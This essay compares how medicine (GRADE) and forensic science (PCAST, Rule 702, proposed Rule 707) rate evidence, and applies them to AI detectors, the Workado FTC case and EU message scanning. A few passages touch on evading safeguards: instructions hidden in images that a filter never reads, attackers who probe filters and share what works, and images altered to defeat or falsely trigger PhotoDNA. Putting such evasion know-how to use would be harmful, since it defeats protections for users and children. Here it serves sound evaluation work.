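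Some of the judgements that feed into a rating are less settled. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues report low agreement between users of RoB 2, a leading tool for assessing risk of bias in trials. They also describe three reviews that set different thresholds for calling a study high-risk: one flaw, two flaws and three flaws. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias results in actual bias. GRADE's defenders reply that reviewers have to state their reasons, so a reader who disagrees with a judgement can find it and work out the rating again. That is a good reply to somebody who reads the reasons, but it doesn't help a minister who sees only the word "moderate".

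Another complaint is that GRADE still favours trials too much. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics have questioned the higher starting level GRADE gives them. In a letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed*, a *BMJ* reader objects that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials. GRADE allows reviewers to mark such trials down, so this is an objection to careless use, which is likely wherever a high rating is worth money.

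Medicine also gives little weight to knowledge of how something works. Guyatt and colleagues call reasoning from mechanisms "less secure" than direct evidence from patients, and they cite the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine against covid-19 as a warning about indirect evidence. Yet in the omicron case, laboratory findings about a mechanism were enough to overturn randomised trials. The two cases are compatible because a treatment needs every step between the laboratory and the patient to go right, so one broken step is enough to make it fail. The same is true of safeguards. If an engineer shows that a filter never reads text inside images, that is good evidence that it will miss instructions hidden there. Showing that the filter does read such text is not enough to establish that it will recognise dangerous instructions.

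The remaining objection is that an average effect may not carry over to a new setting. According to GRADE, true differences in effect between groups of patients are uncommon. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke usually does so for people at both high and low risk, so a panel can apply the same proportion to the local risk. This works because human bodies are much alike. Nobody has shown that AI safeguards are this consistent. One Claude model resisted every attack in a coding environment but not every attack through a graphical interface, which suggests that they aren't. A panel grading AI evidence should therefore lower its rating for a new setting more readily than a medical panel would.

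### Where the method strains when applied to AI

Omicron is the nearest medical parallel to an adversary who adapts, but a fraudster, unlike a virus, can read about the filter, test it and share what works. Introducing a safeguard can therefore change the population that researchers studied beforehand. A panel can partly deal with this by naming the attacker in the question, as the agency did, and by treating static tests as indirect evidence about attackers. It should also set an expiry date for any rating of how well a safeguard withstands attack, which medical panels rarely need to do.

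AI products also change faster than medical ones. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues describe how panels on diabetes technology struggled with glucose monitors, which developed so quickly that much of the evidence concerned obsolete models. The panels could either exclude the old studies or include them and lower the certainty. If an AI filter changed every month, excluding old studies would leave a panel with almost no evidence, while including them would permanently lower its ratings. One remedy is to repeat a small part of the original test on every new version. The panel can still count the older, larger study if the results match, but has to start again if they don't.

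Trials that measure harm are rare for AI safeguards, as they are for most medical tests. Some would be easy to run. A chatbot company could switch on a new filter for a random half of its accounts and compare complaints, blocked requests and confirmed fraud between the two halves. This comparison would miss fraudsters who left for another service, but it would still be much better evidence than a benchmark. No such trial is possible for biological weapons, because attacks are too rare to count and nobody could accept one in the control group.

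Panels would then rate the evidence on the most important outcome as very low certainty for every safeguard against catastrophe. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues maintain that even very low certainty evidence is a better basis for decisions than none, and in medicine a panel can often wait for a better study. For these safeguards, there will never be a better study of the final outcome. A government comparing two of them would therefore have to rely on outcomes earlier in the chain, such as how much skilled effort it takes to get past each one, because the ratings for those outcomes can still differ.

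## How forensic science tests its methods

Forensic science is the closest precedent for AI detectors. Like a detector, a firearms examiner who links a cartridge case to the defendant's gun is making a classification, and courts relied on such classifications for decades before anyone measured how often they were wrong. A judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert has fewer options than a medical panel, which can recommend something even when it rates its evidence as low certainty. The judge can mainly admit the testimony, limit it or exclude it.

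### The legal tests for an expert's method

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington excluded an early lie detector test because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Judges can apply this standard easily, but the field may consist of people who earn their living from the method, so bite-mark comparison would pass if bite-mark examiners all believed in it.

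The Supreme Court dropped general acceptance as the sole test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Federal judges now have to assess a method's reliability themselves. The Court suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
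- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the field generally accepts it.

No single factor is decisive, so a judge may admit a method whose error rate nobody knows. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use the *Frye* test.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party calling a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not, (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury, (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods, and (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had treated these requirements as questions of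 weight, admitting doubtful methods and leaving juries to decide how far to trust them.

### Decades of hair comparison

Forensic examiners compare a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect under a microscope and judge whether features such as colour, thickness and pigment look the same. FBI examiners testified about such comparisons for decades, although nobody knew how often hairs from two different people would look the same to them.

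In 1980 a Washington jury convicted Santae Tribble of murdering a taxi driver. An FBI examiner had testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched Tribble's, and the prosecutor suggested there might be a one in ten million chance that it was someone else's. Tribble spent about 28 years in prison. In 2012, DNA tests showed that one of the 13 hairs from the mask came from a dog and none were Tribble's.

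DNA also let researchers check the method on many hairs. In 2002, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle of the FBI looked at 80 hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable from a known person's, and DNA showed that nine (11%) came from somebody else. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST (2017), called this error rate "stunningly high". The true rate may be higher, because the researchers used a type of DNA that passes from mother to child, and unrelated people sometimes share it.

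The 11% is the share of reported matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate, so it depends partly on how often the police had the right suspect. A committee of specialists conceded to PCAST that nobody knew the error rate for hair comparison, but argued that the discipline was no less scientific as a result. PCAST replied that the unknown error rate was the central issue.

In 2015 the FBI published early results from a review of its examiners' past testimony about hair evidence. The examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials in which that evidence was used against the defendant, and 33 of those 257 trials had ended in death sentences. Nobody had measured the examiners' error rate, so defence lawyers could hardly challenge it in the cross-examination that was supposed to expose such errors.

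### Two kinds of validity

The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, reported in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with high certainty. The report led to a national commission and a new organisation for forensic standards, but it did not settle which methods a court could rely on.

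In 2015, President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology what else scientists could do to help ensure that forensic evidence is valid. The council's report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), covers methods that compare features of a sample, such as a fingerprint, a shoeprint or marks on ammunition, with those of a possible source. The council reviewed more than 2,000 papers and asked two questions about each method.

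Foundational validity concerns the method in general. It requires repeated tests showing that the method can be accurate, with known error rates that are acceptable for the intended use. The same examiner should usually reach the same answer on a second look, and different examiners should usually agree. Agreement is not enough, though, because examiners may share a mistaken belief. PCAST matched foundational validity to part (c) of Rule 702.

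Validity as applied concerns the case in court and corresponds to part (d). The examiner must be able to use the method reliably, must have done so in that case, and must not claim more than the tests support. A valid fingerprint method can therefore produce an invalid result if the examiner skips a step or if the print is far more smudged than any in the studies.

### Why examiners have to sit a test

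Some methods are subjective, meaning they depend heavily on human judgement. PCAST held that only a black-box study can validate such a method. In a black-box study, organisers give many examiners problems whose solutions the organisers know, then count the right and wrong answers without considering how the examiners reached them.

According to PCAST, the other kinds of support that forensic organisations had offered have their uses, but no amount of them can replace a test. Some organisations pointed to research suggesting that no two fingerprints or shoes are identical, but a court needs to know whether an examiner can tell two similar ones apart using only a partial print. Others pointed to experience, but examiners rarely learn whether a verdict in a real case was correct, so they may grow more confident over thousands of cases without becoming more accurate. Accreditation shows that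 a laboratory follows its procedures, but not that the procedures are reliable.

A poorly designed test can make a method look more reliable than it is. In a closed-set study, examiners match each bullet to one of several guns, knowing that the right gun is always present. They can solve hard cases by elimination, and they never face the situation that matters most to an innocent defendant, in which the right gun is missing. Such studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. An AI vendor makes the same mistake if it tests a detector on pairs of essays, one human-written and one machine-written, and counts how often the detector picks the machine-written one.

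### The verdicts

PCAST reached these conclusions:

| Method | Foundationally valid? | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Yes | Well established |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Only within a tested range | Up to three contributors, with the person of interest supplying at least 20% |
| Fingerprints | Yes | Two studies, with upper bounds on the false positive rate of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 |
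| Firearms | Not yet | One sound study, with an upper bound of 1 in 46 |
| Shoeprints matched to one specific shoe | No | No studies of accuracy |
| Microscopic hair comparison | No | No measured false positive rate |
| Bite marks | No | No supporting studies, and considerable evidence of unreliability |

The fingerprint figures came from an FBI study and one by the Miami-Dade police. In the FBI study, examiners made six false matches in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people, not counting those they found inconclusive. This is 1 in 605, with a 95% upper bound of 1 in 306. Examiners in the Miami-Dade study made 42 false matches in 995 such comparisons. As many as 35 of these may have been clerical errors. Leaving them out lowers the upper bound from 1 in 18 to 1 in 73, but a clerical error can still lead to a wrongful conviction. Fingerprint examiners had long told juries that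 their method never erred, so PCAST wanted jurors to hear the measured rates.

The US defence department's forensic centre commissioned the sound study of firearms from the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. The study found a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. At that upper bound, if police compared a cartridge case with 460 innocent people's guns of the same model, they would get about ten false matches. A match is therefore much weaker evidence if police found the gun through a wide search than if they already had good reason to suspect its owner.

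Fingerprints passed even though one of the upper bounds on their error rate was higher than the one for firearms. The firearms method failed because it had only one sound study, and PCAST wanted at least two to show that others could reproduce the result. Passing means that researchers have measured the error rate properly, but not necessarily that it is very low. PCAST wrote in the statistical appendix to its 2016 report that a reliable method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower, depending on the intended use. The rate in the Miami-Dade study was 4.2%, just under that limit.

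### Objections from prosecutors and examiners

The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science needs high standards but objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria for validity. The objection has some merit, because statistics alone can't settle whether one study is enough or two are needed, and scientists can reasonably disagree about how closely test problems must resemble real cases. PCAST conceded that the design of a study was open to debate but maintained that methods had to be tested.

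On the day PCAST released its report, the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST asked for the studies. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed, and none changed its conclusions. In December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

Prosecutors also disputed PCAST's authority, arguing that judges, not scientists, decide what evidence a court may hear. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 chief prosecutors, wrote to Obama to challenge the report's logic. Amie Ely, of the National Association of Attorneys General, correctly pointed out that the report did not bind any court or prosecutor. She also predicted that defence lawyers would probably cite it, and they did. PCAST itself left judges to decide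 whether one sound firearms study, together with weaker ones, was enough to satisfy the law.

Examiners had more technical objections. A fingerprint committee worried that black-box studies would use up the money for research into how examiners reach their conclusions, research that could eventually allow measurement to replace human judgement. PCAST largely agreed, because error rates for fingerprint examination were already known, but said that examiners in a discipline without known rates should either measure them or stop testifying until they had an objective method. Firearms specialists defended studies in which examiners sort whole sets of ammunition, because real investigations often begin that way. PCAST answered that examiners tell juries something more specific, that a particular gun fired a particular cartridge.

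The dispute most relevant to AI concerned probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates a likelihood ratio for whether a given person contributed to a DNA mixture. In a murder case in upstate New York, two competing programs reached different conclusions about whether a sample contained a tiny trace of the defendant's DNA. Mark Perlin, who developed one of them, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because his approach mathematically could not implicate the wrong person. John Buckleton, who developed the other, agreed that tests were needed. PCAST was not persuaded by Perlin because, although the mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, the programs also make assumptions about how DNA behaves, and those can be wrong.

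### How to count "inconclusive"

A later dispute concerns examiners who decline to give a verdict. In the Ames study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared one in 22, and called the remaining 735 inconclusive. The false positive rate depends heavily on what happens to those 735:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
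|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as PCAST did | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Count them as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

In 2020 the researchers Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued that "inconclusive" can be a wrong answer if the evidence is good enough to support a conclusion. They also worried that examiners who know a study is measuring errors can avoid them by declining to answer the difficult questions, then answer similar questions in real cases. Defenders reply that a worn or damaged sample may contain too little information, and that an inconclusive answer doesn't accuse anyone. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun of the right model based on fine marks alone, which may leave "inconclusive" as the only answer they can give.

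It is better to report all three answers separately for matching and non-matching pairs, because it seems unreasonable either to count 735 inconclusive answers as false accusations or to ignore them. Examiners in the Ames study called 11 of 1,090 matching pairs inconclusive, about 1%, compared with 34% of non-matching pairs. An inconclusive answer was thus about 33 times as likely if the cartridge cases came from different guns. This made it good evidence of innocence in that study, although a juror would probably treat it as no evidence.

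AI detectors that can answer "unclear" create the same problem. A vendor can reduce its advertised false positive rate by counting more scores as unclear, without making the tool any better at telling human writing from machine writing. Buyers should ask how often the tool gives each of its three answers on human writing and on machine writing.

### What the courts did

Most courts kept admitting fingerprint and firearms evidence. Judges often cited earlier decisions that had admitted it, or said the defence could raise the error rates in cross-examination. In 2021 the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal of PCAST, rejecting the view that only black-box studies can validate these methods.

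Some judges restricted what examiners could say. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a Washington, D.C., trial judge allowed a firearms examiner to testify only that the defendant's gun could not be excluded as the source. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held, by four votes to three, that the trial court should not have let an examiner state without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's revolver.

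Courts took longer to undo old convictions. In 2020, Mississippi's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Eddie Lee Howard, who had spent more than two decades on death row largely because of a bite-mark match. Researchers had criticised bite-mark comparison long before that. A government that lets officials act on an untested AI detector should expect the same kind of delay, because each decision that relies on the tool becomes a reason to accept it in the next.

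### A threshold or a scale

PCAST judged whether a method passed or failed, while GRADE, medicine's procedure for rating evidence, has four levels of certainty. A GRADE panel rating the Ames study's evidence of accuracy would start at high certainty and might lower it by one level because the examiners knew they were being tested and all the guns were the same model. It would then conclude that firearms examiners "likely" have a low false positive rate, whereas PCAST concluded from the same study that the method did not yet meet scientific standards.

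The organisers of a forensic firearms test fire the guns themselves, so they know every correct answer and can count errors directly, whereas researchers have to estimate a drug's effect. Testers can also count an AI image detector's errors directly, by making the fake images and taking the real photographs themselves, but they would have to estimate how much fraud the detector prevents.

A fingerprint committee had suggested that examiners, like doctors, could rely on experience where studies were missing. PCAST rejected the comparison because a doctor acts for a patient's benefit and with the patient's consent, while an expert witness may help imprison someone who never agreed to the method. Rule 702 also requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, and doctors have no equivalent rule.

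This suggests using a threshold for AI when a tool's verdict falls on one person who has not agreed to it, because the threshold protects that person from a method that nobody has tested properly. A scale is more useful when a government has to choose between several imperfect filters for a whole population, since a threshold may reject all of them while a scale still shows which has the best support. A threshold is also easier to get around through careless wording, because "it passed" leaves out whether the error rate is 1 in 18 or 1 in 306.

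### One student and one flag

Suppose that a university runs all written work through an AI-text detector. The tool gives a chemistry student's lab report a score of 96%, and the university accuses her of cheating. She says that she wrote the report in her second language and corrected it with a grammar checker. (The case and its numbers are invented, but real detectors have a troubled record with such writers.)

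The university first has to show foundational validity. It produces two studies by separate teams that tested the detector on thousands of essays of known origin. The detector caught 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones. This is far better evidence than PCAST found for hair comparison. But the human essays were long, unedited pieces by native speakers, and PCAST held that a method's reliability is established only for the range of problems it was tested on. The detector may therefore be untested on writing like her report, just as DNA software validated on three-person mixtures is untested on five-person mixtures.

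The university's detector needs testing even if software involves no human judgement. PCAST required tests of DNA software too, and the university has even less chance of checking each step of the computation in a detector built on a neural network.

Validity as applied depends on whether the university used the version and threshold from the studies, whether the report was long enough for the tool, and whether the person who ran it pasted in the whole text or only the stiff paragraph on safety procedures. It also depends on whether the disciplinary panel understood that 96% is the tool's score and not the probability that she cheated.

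If one report in ten is AI-written, the studies' error rates imply that about 90% of flags are correct. But if the tool wrongly flags 10% of edited reports by second-language writers, only 47% of flags in that group are correct. The panel can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured the false positive rate for reports like hers.

The university could measure the detector's false positive rate by collecting 300 lab reports that second-language students wrote before chatbots became available, running them through the same grammar checker and giving them to the detector. If the detector flagged none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on that rate at 1%. If it flagged 30, the university would have to drop the score as evidence against the student. Until somebody runs this test, the flag may justify asking her about her experiment, but it cannot prove that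 she cheated.

### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, an expert who relies on AI has to show that the tool is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules noticed that the rule does not clearly apply when there is no expert. A police employee could run a facial recognition program and report its result to the jury without knowing how the program works. If a human examiner had made the same comparison, the judge would have had to check the method.

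The committee proposed a new Rule 707. Under the version it published for comment, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet parts (a) to (d) of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek comments, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records that the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and that the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

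The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise, shared the rule's goals, but its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the wording would probably undermine them by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence. Parties could see a rule that describes how to admit AI output without an expert as an invitation to do so.

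Others thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, or that the committee should write standards for machines instead of borrowing language meant for human witnesses. Some commenters saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that unexplained AI evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and require advance notice to the other side. The new draft keeps the four requirements of Rule 702 but adds that a party will ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. The example in the accompanying note is convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the note, judges should ask whether those tests resembled the case at hand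 and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

The draft gives more weight to explanation than PCAST did. Under the note, judges should usually find a system's result unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert describes the system's training and shows, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. PCAST would have asked for the error rate first. An engineer can give a persuasive account of a facial recognition program that often picks the wrong person, and examiners had persuasive accounts of hair comparison too. For systems that even their developers cannot fully explain, measured error rates are better evidence than explanations.

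The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. It decided to consult technical and legal experts in the autumn, partly to find out whether courts need a rule at all. It also held back a draft on deepfakes because it had found few cases in which courts had to deal with them. Only fifteen judges in a survey of the federal judiciary reported such a case. Under that draft, a party who calls a recording fake would have to produce some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Either side might offer a detector's output as evidence, so the detector's error rates would matter there as well.

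Before the autumn meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has proposed treating AI statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them outside court, and Bellin would extend this rule to what an AI system told them, with exceptions for output that deserves to be admitted. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules fit, because they rely on cross-examination as the remedy and nobody can cross-examine a program. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026)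 summarises his argument that nothing in the current rules squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

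## Policies that rested on overstated results

A judge can exclude a doubtful method from a trial, but nobody has that role when a university buys a detector or a government drafts a law around one. A policy can therefore be based on a doubtful accuracy figure before anyone checks it. This happened with detectors of AI-written text and, to a large extent, with a European plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. Australia was more careful with the age checks behind its social media ban. It paid for a trial and published unflattering results, though ministers described them too generously.

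### AI-text detectors in schools and universities

In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, Turnitin added an AI detector to the plagiarism checker that thousands of universities already used. The company advertised "98% confidence" and said the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Turnitin switched the tool on for existing customers, so many universities never really decided to adopt it. Vanderbilt University said it had less than a day's notice. Schools took up detectors quickly too. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, 68% of teachers said they had used one in the 2023–24 school year.

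Turnitin's figures came from its own tests. To measure false positives, it ran the detector on about 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release. This was sensible, since no student could have used ChatGPT to write them, but outsiders could not examine the papers or check whether some groups of students fared worse. The 1% false positive rate also applied only to documents in which the tool attributed more than a fifth of the text to AI. Turnitin later acknowledged that false positives were more common below that level, and it put the rate for single sentences at about 4%. It also said that it let roughly 15% of AI-written text through to keep false positives down, which readers could not have inferred from the 98% figure.

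OpenAI had released its own detector in January 2023 and published both error rates. The tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, so a flag only about tripled the odds that a text was AI-written. Readers could see from these rates that a flag was weak evidence, and OpenAI withdrew the tool that July.

Vanderbilt found Turnitin's detector unacceptable even at the 1% error rate the company claimed, and disabled it in August 2023. At that rate, the detector could have falsely labeled about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026 after a similar calculation gave almost 1,500 probable false flags among nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. Both universities multiplied an assumed error rate by a number of papers, so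 neither figure is a count of students who faced a false accusation.

Washington State also had evidence from its own disciplinary hearings. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached a hearing board ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's score was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but the score was not enough to determine whether they had.

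The best-known evidence that AI detectors are unfair concerns second-language writers. In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English as AI-written, but were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) both cite this result as evidence against today's detectors. Many early tools measured how predictable each word was, given the words before it, and treated predictable prose as a sign of a machine. People writing in a second language tend to choose common words, so their essays looked machine-made.

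The 61% error rate was a good reason in 2023 not to use those tools on foreign students' essays, but it does not describe the detectors on sale in 2026. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven tested, and the technology has changed since. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with a free one. Pangram Labs' detector, the best of them, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse on passages of medium length or longer. The free one flagged a large share of human writing as AI-generated.

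The accuracy of AI detectors also depends on the kind of text, and most disputes are probably about harder, mixed cases, such as an essay a student wrote and a chatbot polished. A research review from October 2026 still found serious accuracy problems and urged universities to examine other evidence before accusing anyone, according to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026).

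Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detection software, and Cornell considers it unlikely to provide a workable solution. Switching off the detector still leaves these universities with the problem of students using AI to do their assignments. Goldbach cites research by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE, which found that AI tools can complete many unsupervised assignments to a high standard with little effort from the student. The research was based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students.

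### Workado's 98%

While Turnitin left things out of its claims, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said Workado made one without adequate evidence. Workado sold an AI text detector to people who wanted to check online and marketing content, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

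The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) states that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, which was not what Workado's customers were submitting. When testers gave it other kinds of AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time. A customer could have discovered this in an afternoon by testing it on 20 blog posts written by a chatbot. A tool that catches 98% should miss at most one, but this one would have missed about nine.

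The director of the FTC's consumer bureau, Chris Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That may be true, but the 53% figure alone doesn't establish it. The legal analysis applies the figure to AI-generated text, which would make it the tool's sensitivity, the share of AI text it correctly flagged. If the tool also flagged 53% of human text, its verdicts were worthless, but if it flagged only 1%, a flag would have been strong evidence and the tool's fault would have been missing nearly half of the AI text. The agency's published summaries corrected an incomplete claim but also left out the false positive rate, which is needed to tell these cases apart.

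Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none in August 2025. The company may make claims about how well a detector works only if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It has to keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more. According to the FTC's analysis, the order covers detectors of AI-made text, images and video, the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment, though each future violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

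The order sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no test. It binds only Workado, and it came after customers had relied on the tool. But the posting requirement is a good model for buyers, who can use a contract to require any vendor to present the evidence for a claim alongside the claim, on the day the vendor makes it.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to search their users' messages for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted chats. Critics call it "Chat Control". The proposal depended on the claim that software could do the searching accurately, but it covered three different tasks:

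- Finding known images. The software reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of pictures that investigators have already confirmed as abuse.
- Finding new images. A classifier that has learned from examples estimates whether a picture that is in no database shows abuse.
- Finding grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. The software looks for suspicious patterns in a conversation.

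The Commission's impact assessment, the document that sets out the evidence for a proposal, gave a figure for each task:

| Task | Accuracy figure | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | At most one false match in 50 billion | Microsoft's PhotoDNA |
| New images | 99.9% of flags correct, while finding 80% of the abuse images | Thorn's classifier |
| Grooming | 88% of flags correct | Microsoft's text tool |

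All three figures came from the tools' developers. The one for known images is the most believable, because comparing codes is simple and developers can repeat it billions of times. At that rate, a service scanning a billion pictures a day would get a false match about every 50 days. The figure does not cover pictures that somebody put in the database by mistake, and it holds only if nobody interferes. Jonathan Prokos, Matthew Green and colleagues showed in 2023 that small changes to a picture can prevent PhotoDNA from recognising it, and that an attacker can make an innocent picture match.

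Thorn's 99.9% looks almost as good, but it is a positive predictive value, so it depends on how common abuse images were in the test set. Suppose that they made up half of it. To be right in 99.9% of its flags, the classifier would then have to wrongly flag about 0.08% of innocent pictures. If only one picture in a million in people's private messages shows abuse, the same classifier would be right in about 0.1% of its flags. (The two base rates are invented, but nobody thinks that abuse images are as common in family chats as in a laboratory's test set.)

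The grooming figure had the weakest support. Microsoft had cautioned that the 88% came from a single English-language technique trained on a small set of past conversations, and it advised against relying on the figure in discussions of EU policy. The proposed law would have applied to the EU's 24 official languages. Software that scans a conversation also cannot verify the participants' ages, and two adults flirting may use much the same words as an adult messaging a child.

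Thorn, an American organisation co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, campaigns against child abuse and sells detection software. heise's *Chat control & Kutcher* describes a dispute over its contacts with the European Commission. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, recommended that the Commission publish four documents about those contacts. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, and said Thorn had only supplied expertise and had not tried to influence the law. O'Reilly's inquiry found that Thorn and the Commission had also discussed Thorn's business strategy for its products. She noted that much of the information was general or already public, and in 2024 she said she "deeply" regretted the refusal.

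This does not show that Thorn's figures were false. Perhaps the organisations that know most about detection also sell it. But the law would have created a large market for such tools, and the secrecy kept the public from judging how much a supplier had shaped the law.

Later evidence mostly supported separating the three tasks. In 2023 the European Parliament's research service commissioned its own assessment, which found that matching known images was accurate, but that also searching for new images and grooming would produce more reports and a larger share of wrong ones. The German federal police received about 206,000 reports of suspected abuse material in 2024, mostly from American companies. They had to look at every one, and judged 48% irrelevant under criminal law. Some of the reports came from users instead of software, and some pictures are illegal in the United States but not in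 Germany, so the 48% is not the software's error rate, though privacy campaigners often quote it as one.

The companies themselves should have been the best source of real error rates. Interim rules from 2021 let them scan unencrypted messages voluntarily but required them to report their false positives each year. In December 2023, the Commission's first review of those rules found the companies' data too patchy and inconsistent to determine whether the scanning was proportionate. A later assessment apparently gives no clear answer either, according to the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft, cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). After companies had scanned real messages for several years, the Commission still had no reliable figures to replace the suppliers' original ones.

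Child-protection groups have good arguments for scanning, especially for known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, says matching against known images is effective, already in use and protective of privacy. When scanning lacked a legal basis for several months in 2021, abuse reports concerning the EU fell by 58% in the first 18 weeks, according to the American centre that collects them. A coalition of child rights advocates wants a permanent basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming, because a list of known images cannot reveal a child whose abuse nobody has discovered yet.

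Privacy critics object to the scanning itself as well as to its error rates. In a 2021 paper, cryptographers and security researchers argued that scanning messages on people's own devices, before encryption, amounts to bulk interception spread across every phone. On this view, even a perfect detector would be unacceptable. Better accuracy data could establish how many innocent people's messages a stranger would read, but it could not settle an objection based on rights.

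The law has since narrowed towards the task with the best evidence. In November 2025 the Council of member states' governments approved a version without the explicit duty to scan. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, Tsai (2025) quotes opponents who feared that companies would still feel pressed to scan "voluntarily". In March 2026 the Parliament rejected automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, according to an update to the same post.

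The interim rules lapsed in April 2026, and the member states revived them in July. Companies may again scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Talks on permanent rules continue. A sixth round between the institutions ended in September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, credited Parliament's negotiators with stopping a deal to permanently legalise mass scanning (*Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, 2026).

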